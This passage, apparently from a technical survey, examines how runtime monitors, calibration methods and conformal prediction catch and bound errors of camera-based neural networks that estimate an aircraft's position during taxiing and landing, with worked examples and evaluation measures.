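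The model's uncertainty also rose on images from a foggy noon and a clear evening at 6 pm, conditions that were not in its training data. Asaadi and colleagues suggest using such a rise as an alarm. The 68% and 91% figures are for noon images only, so they don't measure how accurate the predicted errors were in fog or in the evening.

The Gaussian process is also not fully independent of the network, because it uses the network's activations as input. The pale seam could therefore make it fail in the same way as the distance and box checks. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that very different images can have similar features.

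A sequel, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), replaces the Gaussian process, because it needed too much computation for images, with 280 decision trees trained to assign each image directly to one of nine ranges of true CTE. A dynamic Bayesian network, which updates probabilities over time, combines the trees' output with the aircraft's earlier position, the perception network's estimates and a flag for outlier images. It computes the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. The monitor raises an alarm if the probability of being farther away reaches 30%.

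The Bayesian model helped most where the perception network was badly biased. On overcast images from 12:15 pm, one version of the network recognised only 1% of cases where the aircraft was more than 2 metres from the line. The Bayesian model recognised 99% of them, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of cases where the aircraft was within the limit. On clear images from 11:45 am, the network recognised 20% and the Bayesian model 80%, with a 2% false alarm rate. Asaadi and colleagues built the model from about 37,000 images, separate from the network's training images. Both sets came from the same simulated conditions, so a condition missing from one was probably missing from the other.

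The size of an estimation error doesn't always show whether the aircraft is in danger. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) compared ways of training a classifier to recognise images on which TaxiNet fails. Labels based on the size of the error were a poor match for failures of the whole system, possibly because the controller can recover from some errors. Disagreement among five versions of TaxiNet was not an accurate guide to these failures either. The study's preferred labels come from reachability analysis, which calculates the starting positions from which the aircraft will leave the runway.

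### Keypoints that must fit one position

Valentin and colleagues check whether the parts of a single output are consistent with each other, in a system for landing rather than taxiing. The network marks the four corners of the runway in the image and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. The system uses the corners' known positions on the ground to calculate the aircraft's pose, which consists of three position coordinates and three angles. The four corners provide eight measurements, one horizontal and one vertical for each corner. Only six are needed to determine the pose, so the extra two make it possible to check whether the measurements are consistent.

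Satellite navigation receivers use the same principle in receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and the time, so a fifth can reveal that one of the signals is wrong. For the runway, the test has five steps:

1. Find the pose that best fits the four marked corners, giving less weight to corners with a large standard deviation.
2. Calculate where the corners should appear in the image if that pose is correct.
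3. Subtract the marked positions from the calculated ones to obtain the residuals.
4. Divide each residual by its standard deviation, square the results and add them up.
5. Reject the output if the sum is above a threshold.

If the network's errors follow the predicted bell curves, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. A threshold of 9.2 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of good images produce a larger sum. Valentin and colleagues describe this test in their text, but their printed algorithm rejects an output when the chi-squared density is high, which would throw out the corners that fit best.

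In a simpler example, the only unknown is a sideways shift of the runway in the image, and the true shift is 10 pixels. Each of four keypoints gives a measurement of the shift with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, and the best fit is the average of the four measurements. Fitting one unknown to four measurements leaves three degrees of freedom, so the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 11.3.

| Case | Four measurements | Fitted shift | Sum of squared residuals | Result |
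|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 10.2, 9.8, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.1 | Accept |
| One wrong by 8 pixels | 10.2, 9.8, 10.1, 17.9 | 12.0 | 46.5 | Reject |
| One wrong by 3 pixels | 10.2, 9.8, 10.1, 12.9 | 10.75 | 6.3 | Accept |
| All wrong by 8 pixels | 18.2, 17.8, 18.1, 17.9 | 18.0 | 0.1 | Accept |

When one keypoint is wrong by 8 pixels, no single shift fits all four measurements, so the sum is far above the threshold. An error of 3 pixels in one keypoint passes, but it moves the fitted shift by less than a pixel. The last case is dangerous because all four keypoints fit the same wrong shift, so the sum is as small as when they are all correct. Valentin and colleagues state that the test gets weaker as the errors become more correlated and cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. A network that marked the corners of a parallel runway of the same size would pass, because those corners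 exactly fit a possible pose with the aircraft displaced to one side.

Valentin and colleagues trained and tested the system on LARD, a public set of runway images, with 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. The sums for the validation images closely followed the expected chi-squared curve. To simulate a common failure, they moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres, and the new sums were clearly separate from the ordinary ones. Because they tried only this one large artificial fault, the experiment doesn't show how small an error the check can detect. The check also depends on the predicted standard deviations. If these were twice as large, the sum of 46.5 in the table would fall to 11.6, barely above the threshold.

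TaxiNet's output can't be tested in this way because it consists of two numbers for two unknowns, with no extra measurement to check them against. A taxiing network would have to mark several points whose true positions are on a map. If it mistook the pale seam for the centreline, points along the seam alone would agree with each other and pass. Adding the edges of the pavement could expose the mistake. On a taxiway 23 metres wide, the centreline should be 11.5 metres from each edge, but the seam is 9.6 metres from one and 13.4 metres from the other.

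### Rules about how the estimates change

An aircraft can't jump sideways, so a sequence of estimates can reveal an error that no single estimate shows. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) applied this idea to a centreline-tracking system in the X-Plane flight simulator. NASA, its contractor KBR and Boeing collaborated on the study. Like TaxiNet, the system's network estimates CTE and HE from camera images.

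He and colleagues combined two tools, SYSAI and R2U2. SYSAI analyses the system before it goes into operation. It runs simulations from different starting conditions and builds a statistical model of when the system succeeds, concentrating new runs near the boundary between success and failure. R2U2 runs on board as a monitor and checks rules once or ten times a second. The rules are written in temporal logic, which extends ordinary true-or-false statements with time limits and expressions such as "always" and "until".

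One rule raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees persists for more than ten seconds. The alarm condition ends only when the error falls to 8 degrees or less, so small fluctuations around 10 degrees do not keep resetting it. Other rules tolerate brief faults because the controller can correct the effects. For example, the heading error may leave the range from −10 to 10 degrees for less than two seconds, and engineers can limit such lapses to three in any 20 seconds.

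Waiting reduces false alarms but gives a real error more time to push the aircraft off course. Another rule keeps the aircraft below 5 metres per second. At that speed, a true heading error of 10 degrees would carry it 8.7 metres sideways in ten seconds. This is less than the 40 feet (12.2 metres) that He and colleagues used as a safety limit in much of their analysis, but more than the 8 metres at which Păsăreanu and colleagues count the aircraft as off the taxiway.

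*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) builds on a 2023 conference paper of the same title and extends the approach with a much longer list of rules. The table gives some of these rules in plain words.

| Rule | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| CTE and HE must not stay constant for long | Frozen output |
| CTE and HE must not change too fast | Sudden misreading of the image |
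| Near the right edge, the aircraft must not keep pointing right | Drift off the runway |
| CTE must not oscillate | Unstable steering |
| Brightness and blur must stay within limits | Darkness, fog or a camera fault |
| The system may operate only from 9 am to 2:30 pm | Lighting unlike that in the training images |

The limit on the rate of change could detect the network switching from the centreline to the pale seam. An aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second with a heading error of 5 degrees moves sideways by about 4 centimetres in a tenth of a second, but the estimate jumps by 1.9 metres. The estimates change smoothly again after the jump, so the monitor has to keep the alarm active. If the seam starts at the centreline and gradually moves away, there is no jump to detect. The rule about the right edge doesn't help either, because it uses the network's own CTE. He and Schumann add satellite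 positioning as another source of evidence but do not treat its measurements as verified.

SYSAI supplies many of the thresholds. In one analysis, it varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and counted a run as successful if the CTE stayed below a chosen limit. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet (9.1 metres), about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet (15.2 metres). These limits are about six to ten times Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement for TaxiNet, so thresholds based on them protect more against leaving the runway than against tracking the line poorly. R2U2 can store the boundary of the safe starting conditions as a simple shape, such as an ellipse, and check it quickly.

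The rule about operating hours also came from simulation. With the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only from about 9 am to 1 pm. Earlier images were too dark, and by 3 pm the aircraft's shadow was in view, much as in the tests by Fremont and colleagues. The later rule sets the cut-off at 2:30 pm, after the end of the satisfactory period in simulation.

Dirt or an insect on the lens requires a different kind of rule, because its effect depends on where it sits. He and colleagues represented it as a black square and used SYSAI to find which positions made the system fail. Many positions were harmless, but the risky ones lay near the horizon and close to the front wheel, where the network probably looks for the centreline. A monitor that responded to every spot would therefore raise many false alarms.

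Their monitor uses a conventional image-processing program to locate the obstruction, then compares the location with SYSAI's risk map to calculate a weighted risk value. Temporal rules check that the obstruction persists and that darkness is not the cause. In the later study, He and Schumann mapped the effect of dirt on two networks. The more accurate network was sensitive to dirt in certain places, while the other was less affected by dirt. Each trained network therefore needs its own risk map. The two studies report how often taxiing runs succeeded, but not how many errors the monitor missed or false alarms it raised.

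### What each check shares with the perception network

All these checks use the network's camera in some way, but they differ in what else they share with the network and what new information they add.

| Check | Shared training data | Shared features or outputs | New information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image properties | Yes | None | None |
| Autoencoder | Yes | None | None |
| Gaussian process | In part | Internal activations | Measured errors on known images |
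| Decision trees and Bayesian network | Same simulated conditions | CTE and HE estimates | Measured positions and typical aircraft motion |
| Keypoint residuals | Yes, for the standard deviations | Keypoints | Surveyed runway shape |
| Temporal rules | Thresholds from simulating the same system | CTE and HE estimates | Time, speed and limits on motion |

Sharing the camera matters less when a fault visibly changes the image, as dirt on the lens does, than when the image looks normal but lacks the information needed to find the centreline. A second model working from that image would lack the same information, whatever its design.

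Whether a check should share the perception network's training data depends on the type of check. An autoencoder should be trained on the same images as the network, because it is used to detect inputs that differ from those images. If it were also trained on afternoon images, it would fail to flag shadows that were absent from the network's training data. A second model that estimates the aircraft's position should be trained on different conditions, because otherwise it can make the same mistakes as the network, as members of an ensemble can.

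Sharing activations ties a monitor most closely to the network, because a Gaussian process that reads them cannot recover a detail the network has already discarded. Keypoint residuals and temporal rules also start from the network's outputs, but they compare them with facts that don't come from the camera or the training images, such as the taxiway's width on a map or the way an aircraft moves. They can expose a confident error if it conflicts with those facts. Because all these monitors depend on the network, engineers can't calculate the rate of missed errors by multiplying the network's failure rate by the monitor's, which would assume that the two fail independently. If 1 image in 1,000 contains a seam that causes both to fail, at least 1 estimate in 1,000 is a missed error, however rarely either fails on other images.

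## Calibration: turning a score into a probability or an error bound

An ensemble spread of 0.2 metres, a SCOD score of 0.9 and a reconstruction error of 0.0025 are all confidence scores, but none shows how often an estimate with that score is wrong. To calibrate a score, engineers run the network and its monitor on labelled images not used in training and measure how the errors vary with the score. They can then check the score, correct it, or replace it with an error bound in metres.

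### Checking a score against results

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. In symbols:

P(correct | score = p) = p, for every p

A method that produces intervals is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the true CTE on 90% of images, its 50% intervals on 50% of images, and so on for every other rate.

Exact scores rarely repeat, so engineers sort a classifier's images into bins of similar scores. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct classifications in each bin against the bin's average score. If the network is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show that it is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving each bin b a weight proportional to its number of images n_b:

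ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in b − average score in b|

The table gives invented results for 1,000 images.

| Scores in the bin | Images | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.035 = 0.065. The top bin has the smallest gap, but it matters most for taxiing because the aircraft will act on these estimates. Its average score of 0.98 implies 14 errors in 700 images, but the network made 49, three and a half times as many. Per image, the ECE counts this fall from 0.98 to 0.93 half as much as a fall from 0.60 to 0.50.

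Intervals need two checks. The average coverage error compares the stated rate with the observed one at many levels, for example every whole percentage from 1% to 99%, and averages the gaps. A method can pass this check with intervals that are too wide on easy images and too narrow on hard ones. Engineers therefore also sort the images by predicted standard deviation, divide them into B bins, and compare prediction with result in each bin. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) is

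ENCE = (1/B) Σ |r_b − s_b| / s_b

where r_b is the root-mean-square error in bin b and s_b is the root-mean-square predicted standard deviation. A bin with predictions of 0.2 metres and actual errors of 0.3 metres contributes 0.5 to the sum.

Sharpness is a separate property that describes how narrow the predictions are. Valentin and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every day. The forecast is calibrated if that chance matches the yearly average, but it ignores the season. A taxiing monitor that always produced a 90% interval of 4 metres either side could be calibrated in the same way, but its intervals would always be too wide to satisfy Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement.

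### Temperature scaling and variance recalibration

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's probabilities with a single number, the temperature T. Klushyn and colleagues credit the method to Guo and colleagues (2017). It has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, run it on held-out labelled images and store the logits.
2. Divide all the logits by T and compute the softmax probabilities.
3. Average −ln p over the images, where p is the probability of the correct class, and adjust T until this average is as small as possible.
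4. In operation, divide the logits of every new image by this T.

Suppose a two-class network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.98 on every held-out image but is right on only 93% of them. A probability of 0.98 corresponds to a difference of 3.89 between the two logits, and 0.93 to a difference of 2.59. The best temperature is the ratio of these differences, about 1.5.

Dividing the logits by T never changes which class comes first. With T = 2, the top score in the earlier example with logits of 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0 falls from 0.82 to 0.54. The top score for the unfamiliar image, whose logits were twice as large, falls from 0.98 to 0.82, so it is still higher than the familiar image's.

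For a regression network, engineers multiply each predicted standard deviation σ by a constant τ. They again choose the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood on held-out images, which for a bell curve is

τ² = (1/n) Σ ((yᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

Suppose five held-out errors are 2, 1.5, 1, 2 and 2 times their predicted standard deviations. The mean square is 3.05, so τ, its square root, is 1.75, and a σ of 0.2 metres becomes 0.35 metres. If a sixth image had an error of ten predicted standard deviations, τ would rise to 4.4 and every interval would become two and a half times as wide.

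Klushyn and colleagues encountered such outliers when they recalibrated networks that locate people's joints in ordinary photographs. They calibrated on 20% of a public validation set and evaluated on the rest, with a separate τ for each type of keypoint. They trace the outliers to the loss used to train these networks. It levels off as a keypoint's error grows, so training gains little from correcting a keypoint that is far out of place. They fitted a Student-t distribution as an alternative to the bell curve. It has an extra parameter for how common large errors are.

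The table gives their results for the small version of one network, YOLO26-Pose. Lower values are better. The last two rows are for RLE, an uncertainty output that comes with the network.

| Uncertainty estimate | Average coverage error | ENCE |
|---|---|---|
| Added layers, uncalibrated | 0.047 | 0.053 |
| Added layers, bell curve rescaled by τ | 0.055 | 0.043 |
| Added layers, Student-t | 0.006 | 0.030 |
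| Built-in RLE, uncalibrated | 0.042 | 0.394 |
| Built-in RLE, after temperature scaling | 0.014 | 0.355 |

Rescaling the bell curve brought the predicted variances closer to the actual errors but made the coverage slightly worse, probably because the outliers raised τ for the ordinary keypoints too. The Student-t distribution improved both. It also gave the best coverage for the other three networks, although for the large YOLO26-Pose its ENCE was slightly higher than without calibration.

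Recalibration left the ranking of the keypoints by uncertainty unchanged. Klushyn and colleagues measured how well the uncertainties separated accurate keypoints from inaccurate ones, and the small YOLO26-Pose scored 0.927 before and after both corrections, compared with 0.769 for a random order. A monitor that rejected the most uncertain 5% of keypoints would therefore reject practically the same ones after recalibration. Recalibration does give the uncertainties a meaningful scale, so engineers can set a threshold in pixels or metres.

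The rescaled RLE output has a quarter of the rescaled bell curve's coverage error but eight times its ENCE. The RLE intervals are about the right size on average, but they do not reflect the differences between easy and hard keypoints.

### A calibrated score that fails in the rain

Suppose 90% of a taxiing system's images show clear weather and 10% show rain. The perception network is wrong on 1% of the clear images and 41% of the rainy ones. Its overall error rate is

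0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05

If a network is wrong on 9 of 900 clear images and 41 of 100 rainy ones, it is right on 95% of the 1,000 images. A monitor that gives every image a score of 95% is then perfectly calibrated on this set. All the images fall into one bin, the share correct equals the score, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. On a wet afternoon, however, every image is rainy, and the aircraft acts on a stated confidence of 95% while about two in five estimates are wrong.

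A monitor that gave clear images a score of 99% and rainy ones 59% would also have an ECE of zero, and with a threshold of 90% it would reject exactly the rainy images. The ECE is the same for both monitors, but the negative log-likelihood, which rewards sharpness as well as calibration, is 0.199 for the constant score and 0.118 for the one that depends on the weather.

Temperature scaling does not improve the constant score, which is already right on average. Engineers have to calibrate within groups, here by fitting one correction to clear images and another to rainy ones. They can also report the worst group's result alongside the average. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) recommend this as a routine test in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. In their example, the method is always right for a group that makes up 90% of the data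 and always wrong for the other 10%, so it is still right 90% of the time on average.

Each group needs its own labelled images. With 100 rainy images, the measured 59% could easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low. With 1,000, the margin is about 3 points, but if rain makes up a tenth of all taxiing, engineers must record about 10,000 images to get them. Combining three kinds of weather, four times of day, two pavement states and five airports gives 120 groups, which need 120,000 images at 1,000 each. The system must also determine which group applies during operation. A weather report can identify rain but not a pale repair seam on the taxiway, and engineers can't create a group for a hazard they haven't thought of.

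### Deriving an error bound from held-out errors

Split conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. To find a bound for CTE with an allowed miss rate a, such as 5%, engineers take these steps:

1. Collect n labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Compute the size of the network's error on each one, |estimate − true CTE|.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
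4. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounding up to a whole number.
5. Take the k-th error in the list as q. For every new estimate ŷ, the interval runs from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

With n = 199 and a = 0.05, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190. The half-width q is the 190th smallest held-out error, so nine errors are larger. If q is 0.42 metres, the interval for an estimate of 0.6 metres is 0.18 to 1.02 metres.

The proof assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every order of the n + 1 images is equally likely. Its error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 in the combined list. The new error is no larger than q exactly when its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1), or 190/200 = 95% in the example. Rounding up in step 4 ensures that this probability is at least 1 − a. The proof does not require the network to be accurate, but a poor network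 has large errors and therefore a large q.

Using the same half-width for every image has the same problem as the constant score. In the rain example, if "wrong" means more than 0.5 metres from the true value, an interval of 0.5 metres either side contains the true CTE on 95% of all images but only 59% of rainy ones. To make the width vary, engineers can divide each held-out error by a confidence score, such as a predicted σ or an ensemble's spread, before sorting. They then multiply the ratio at the chosen rank by each new image's score. If that ratio is 2.1, an image with a σ of 0.1 metres gets an interval of 0.21 metres either side, and one with a σ of 0.5 metres gets 1.05 metres.

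Conformal prediction keeps its guarantee with any score, but Angelopoulos and Bates stress that a bad score leads to useless intervals. For the pale seam, the five ensemble members had a spread of 0.01 metres around an estimate of 0.10 metres, which gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.12 metres. The aircraft was 2 metres from the centreline, outside this interval, but the guarantee allows 5% of intervals to miss and this is one of them.

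For a classifier, engineers sort one minus the predicted probability of the true class, and the output is a set of classes instead of an interval. With q = 0.9, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.1. For the logits 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0, it contains the top two classes, with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.11. Scarbro and colleagues use such sets of possible aircraft positions to restrict the steering actions.

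### The data needed for very small miss rates

The k-th error exists only if k is no larger than n. This requires (n + 1)(1 − a) ≤ n, which simplifies to

n ≥ 1/a − 1

With fewer images, the method can only return an infinitely wide interval. The table shows the minimum number of images for several miss rates and how long a camera would take to record them at ten per second.

| Allowed miss rate | Fewest held-out images | Recording time |
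|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2 seconds |
| 1% | 99 | 10 seconds |
| 0.1% | 999 | 100 seconds |
| One in a million | 999,999 | 28 hours |
| One in a billion | 999,999,999 | 3.2 years |

These times are large underestimates, because images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If only one image every ten seconds counted as new, calibrating for a miss rate of one in a million would take about 2,800 hours of taxiing with accurately measured positions.

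At the minimum n, the half-width is the largest error in the calibration set. If one image in a million has an error of 3 metres, every interval extends 3 metres either side of the estimate, so the system can never establish that the aircraft is within 1.5 metres of the line. A single mislabelled image would have the same effect. For rare errors, conformal prediction can therefore give a bound that is valid but too wide to use for steering.

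The minimum also doesn't guarantee the chosen rate for one particular calibration set. The 95% in the example is an average over all the sets of 199 images that engineers might have collected. For a single set, the true coverage follows a beta distribution and here usually lies between about 92% and 97.5%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 images for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

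### What the guarantee averages over

The conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and new images drawn from the same source. It doesn't hold for the particular image the camera has just taken, because that image may be of a kind on which the network usually fails. Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee the chosen rate for every possible input without further assumptions. The guarantee also doesn't apply to rainy images considered separately, or to an airport that supplied no calibration images.

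The coverage guarantee also does not apply to each taxi run separately. Ten minutes of taxiing at ten images per second produces 6,000 position estimates, and a 5% miss rate allows the true position to fall outside the interval for 300 of them. If those 300 are consecutive, the true position is outside the interval for 30 seconds, but the average miss rate is the same as if they were scattered.

Successive frames are not exchangeable, because their order matters: each one resembles its neighbours. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, calculated how much coverage this can cost. If the series is stationary, so that its statistical behaviour does not change over time, the coverage is at least

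1 − a − (τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ))

for whichever gap τ makes the loss smallest. Here τ is a number of frames, and β(τ) measures how strongly parts of the series that far apart still depend on each other. Suppose images more than 10 seconds apart are practically unrelated, which means τ = 100 at ten images per second. With n = 1,999, the loss is at most 5 percentage points, so a nominal 95% is at least 90%. With n = 19,999, the loss is at most half a point.

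This result explains why conformal prediction often works well on correlated data, but its assumptions fit taxiing poorly. The calibration data and the new image are assumed to be parts of one stationary series. Engineers would calibrate on earlier test runs, where they had a reference position, and the aircraft would taxi on another day. Even within one run, the images don't form a stationary series if the route leads from open tarmac into the shadow of a terminal.

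Correlation also makes the coverage of a single run much less predictable. If misses come in bursts, so that 600 frames contain only as much information as 12 independent ones, the standard deviation of the observed coverage around 95% rises from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. A run with 85% coverage is then unremarkable. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derived formulas for this variation and showed that under very strong dependence the observed coverage doesn't follow a bell curve, however long the series is.

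*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) acknowledges that its data violate exchangeability and tries to reduce the effect by randomly selecting 10% of the samples in each calibration run to space them out in time. This leaves 481 calibration samples from seven refuelling runs. With a target of 90%, the intervals contained the true value in 716 of 790 samples from one further flight, or 90.6%. The agreement is encouraging, but 790 samples from a single flight provide far less evidence than 790 independent samples would, so the result is little evidence of coverage on other flights.

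### Extensions and what they cost

Several versions of conformal prediction relax the exchangeability assumption. Barber and Pananjady survey the versions for time series, and Angelopoulos and Bates describe calibration by group.

| Version | What it allows | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration for each group | Different error rates in rain and sunshine | At least 1/a − 1 images per group, and a way to identify the group in operation |
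| Weighted errors | A different mix of conditions in operation | Knowledge of how the mix has changed |
| Blocks of consecutive frames | Correlation within a block | Blocks that are roughly exchangeable with each other |
| Ensemble methods for time series | Correlated errors | A network whose estimates converge on the truth as training data grow |
| Online adjustment | Arbitrary changes over time | The true value after each estimate |

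With weighting, if rain makes up 10% of the calibration images but 50% of the images in operation, each rainy error counts five times and each clear one about 0.56 times when engineers rank the errors to set the interval. The interval widens because large errors now have more weight. If the calibration set contains no snow, however, there are no snow errors to weight.

Online adjustment is attractive because it needs no model of how conditions change. The method widens the next intervals when one misses the true CTE and narrows them slightly when one contains it, so that the long-run miss rate approaches the target. But detecting a miss requires the true CTE, which the aircraft doesn't have in operation. The method would therefore suit a test vehicle with an accurate reference position better than an aircraft in service.

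Grouping images into blocks leaves fewer units for calibration. If each block is a whole taxi run, 1,000 runs of 6,000 images provide 1,000 units instead of six million, but the result applies to a whole run, which is closer to what matters for safety. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) similarly calibrates an alarm over a whole simulated taxi run.

### Results on runway images

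The most recent calibration results for runway perception come from landing. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025), the network draws a box around the runway, and the next stage of the landing system crops the image to this box and looks for the runway's corners. The system's position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three corners in view, so a box that is slightly too small is worse than one that is slightly too large.

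For each side of the box, Zouzou and colleagues recorded how far the true edge lay outside the predicted one and applied the conformal ranking to these distances. They allowed a miss rate of 30% for the whole box and split it equally among the four sides, 7.5% each. This split, called the Bonferroni correction, ensures that the enlarged box contains the whole true box in at least 70% of cases. They enlarged the boxes either by a fixed number of pixels or in proportion to the box's width and height.

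Conformal mean average precision (C-mAP) runs from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true box sufficiently and contains the whole runway.

| Detector and type of margin | Coverage (target 70%) | Average margin per side (pixels) | C-mAP before | C-mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 | 0.8 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 | 0.8 | 55.8 |
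| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 | 1.3 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 | 1.3 | 52.7 |

Without added margins, both detectors scored about 97 or 98 on the usual measure, which is based only on overlap, but almost none of their boxes contained the entire runway. Adding margins of 7 to 12 pixels made the boxes contain it in most images. Coverage is above the target in every case, probably because the Bonferroni correction is conservative.

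A 70% target is modest for landing, since about a quarter of the boxes still cut off part of the runway. A stricter target needs more data, and dividing the miss rate a among four sides raises the minimum number of images to 4/a − 1. For a miss rate of 0.1%, that is 3,999 images, more than the 2,315 in the study's whole test set. The coverage figures also combine real and synthetic images, but the detectors were trained only on synthetic ones, so coverage on the real images alone could be lower.

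Klushyn and colleagues had much more data for their landing test, an internal collection of over a million real images of approaches to several airports. The images cover the approach from about 6,000 metres out to touchdown, by day, at night and in twilight. The team reserved 5% of them, more than 50,000, for calibration. They used the rescaled bell curve instead of the Student-t distribution because the navigation software that receives the results assumes bell curves.

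The method worked better on runways than on people. The observed coverage stayed close to the stated rate at all levels, and the predicted variances matched the squared errors well. Klushyn and colleagues attribute this to the simpler task, since a runway has a fixed shape and its corners are rarely hidden. Calibration was also similar for runways that looked small and those that looked large. To achieve this, they gave small objects more weight in training and calibration, a form of balancing between groups. They report the percentages of the data split but not whether images from the same approach stayed together. If some approaches supplied both calibration and test images, the results would look better than those for a new approach.

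Klushyn and colleagues' corner uncertainties were well calibrated in pixels, but less so after conversion into an uncertainty about the aircraft's position in metres. The conversion treats the geometry as locally linear, which is inaccurate at long range, where a small error in the image corresponds to a large one in position. It also assumes that the camera's mounting and optics are known exactly. A taxiing system that calculated CTE from points it located on the pavement could face this second problem too, so engineers should calibrate the final CTE as well as the points in the image.

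The foggy approach on which the network failed shows that calibration has limits even with 50,000 images. Valentin and colleagues likewise expect their uncertainties to be calibrated only on data to which the network generalises well.

Both landing studies also measure calibration only for runways the network has found. Zouzou and colleagues pair each predicted box with a true one before they measure the distances, so a runway with no box does not count. Klushyn and colleagues' evaluation method leaves out detections that match the true object poorly. TaxiNet produces a CTE for every image, so a calibration test on taxiing would include its worst mistakes, such as following the pale seam, if the test images contained such a seam.

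## Testing a confidence monitor

Calibration shows how often estimates with a given score are wrong. Once engineers have chosen a threshold, they also need to know how many wrong estimates and how many correct ones the monitor rejects. They count both by running the network and the monitor on labelled images.

### Detection, false alarms and coverage

In an earlier example, a perception network was wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and its monitor could be set to either of two thresholds. The same counts give four standard measures.

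| Measure | No monitor | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (wrong estimates rejected) | 0% | 40 of 50, or 80% | 46 of 50, or 92% |
| False-alarm rate (correct estimates rejected) | 0% | 95 of 950, or 10% | 300 of 950, or 32% |
| Coverage (estimates accepted) | 100% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Selective risk (accepted estimates that are wrong) | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

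AUROC, used earlier to compare how well scores detect unfamiliar images, can also measure how well they detect errors. It is then the chance that a randomly chosen wrong estimate has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen correct one. AUROC covers every threshold, including many that no engineer would use, such as those that reject half of all correct estimates.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. They object to AUROC because some confidence methods alter the network, for example by adding dropout. If the altered network makes extra errors that are easy to recognise, AUROC can improve even though the system has become worse, whereas AURC counts those errors against the method. They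 compared many confidence scores on image classifiers, and the largest softmax probability, one of the simplest, did best overall.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) points out that an ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, which lowers its risk-coverage curve, and therefore its AURC, even if its scores are no better at identifying errors. AURC is therefore suited to comparing complete systems, while AUROC is more useful for comparing monitors on one fixed network.

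AURC also suits a network that estimates CTE because the risk can be an average error in metres. With AUROC, engineers must first choose a tolerance and label every estimate right or wrong. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) uses AURC similarly for networks that trace structures in medical scans, where an outline can be slightly or badly wrong.

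### Why most alarms can be false

A network that steers an aircraft should be wrong far less often than 5% of the time. Suppose it is wrong on 1 frame in 1,000, and the monitor detects 99% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even with only this one threshold, its AUROC would be 0.99. In a million frames, the counts are:

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 wrong estimates | 990 | 10 |
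| 999,000 correct estimates | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms, or 9%, are real. At ten frames a second, the monitor raises a false alarm about every ten seconds and misses an error about every 2.8 hours. An aircraft that braked at every alarm could hardly taxi, and a pilot who saw ten false warnings for each real one would probably start to ignore them.

If the monitor caught 99.9% of errors, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%, because correct estimates far outnumber errors.

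Engineers can also require several alarms in a row before the aircraft reacts. If frames were independent, the probability of three consecutive false alarms would be one in a million, and this would happen about once every 28 hours. But whatever causes a false alarm in one frame, such as a patch of wet asphalt, is usually still in view a tenth of a second later. If false alarms came in runs of 50 frames, a run would occur about every eight minutes, and requiring three alarms in a row would stop almost none of them.

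### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

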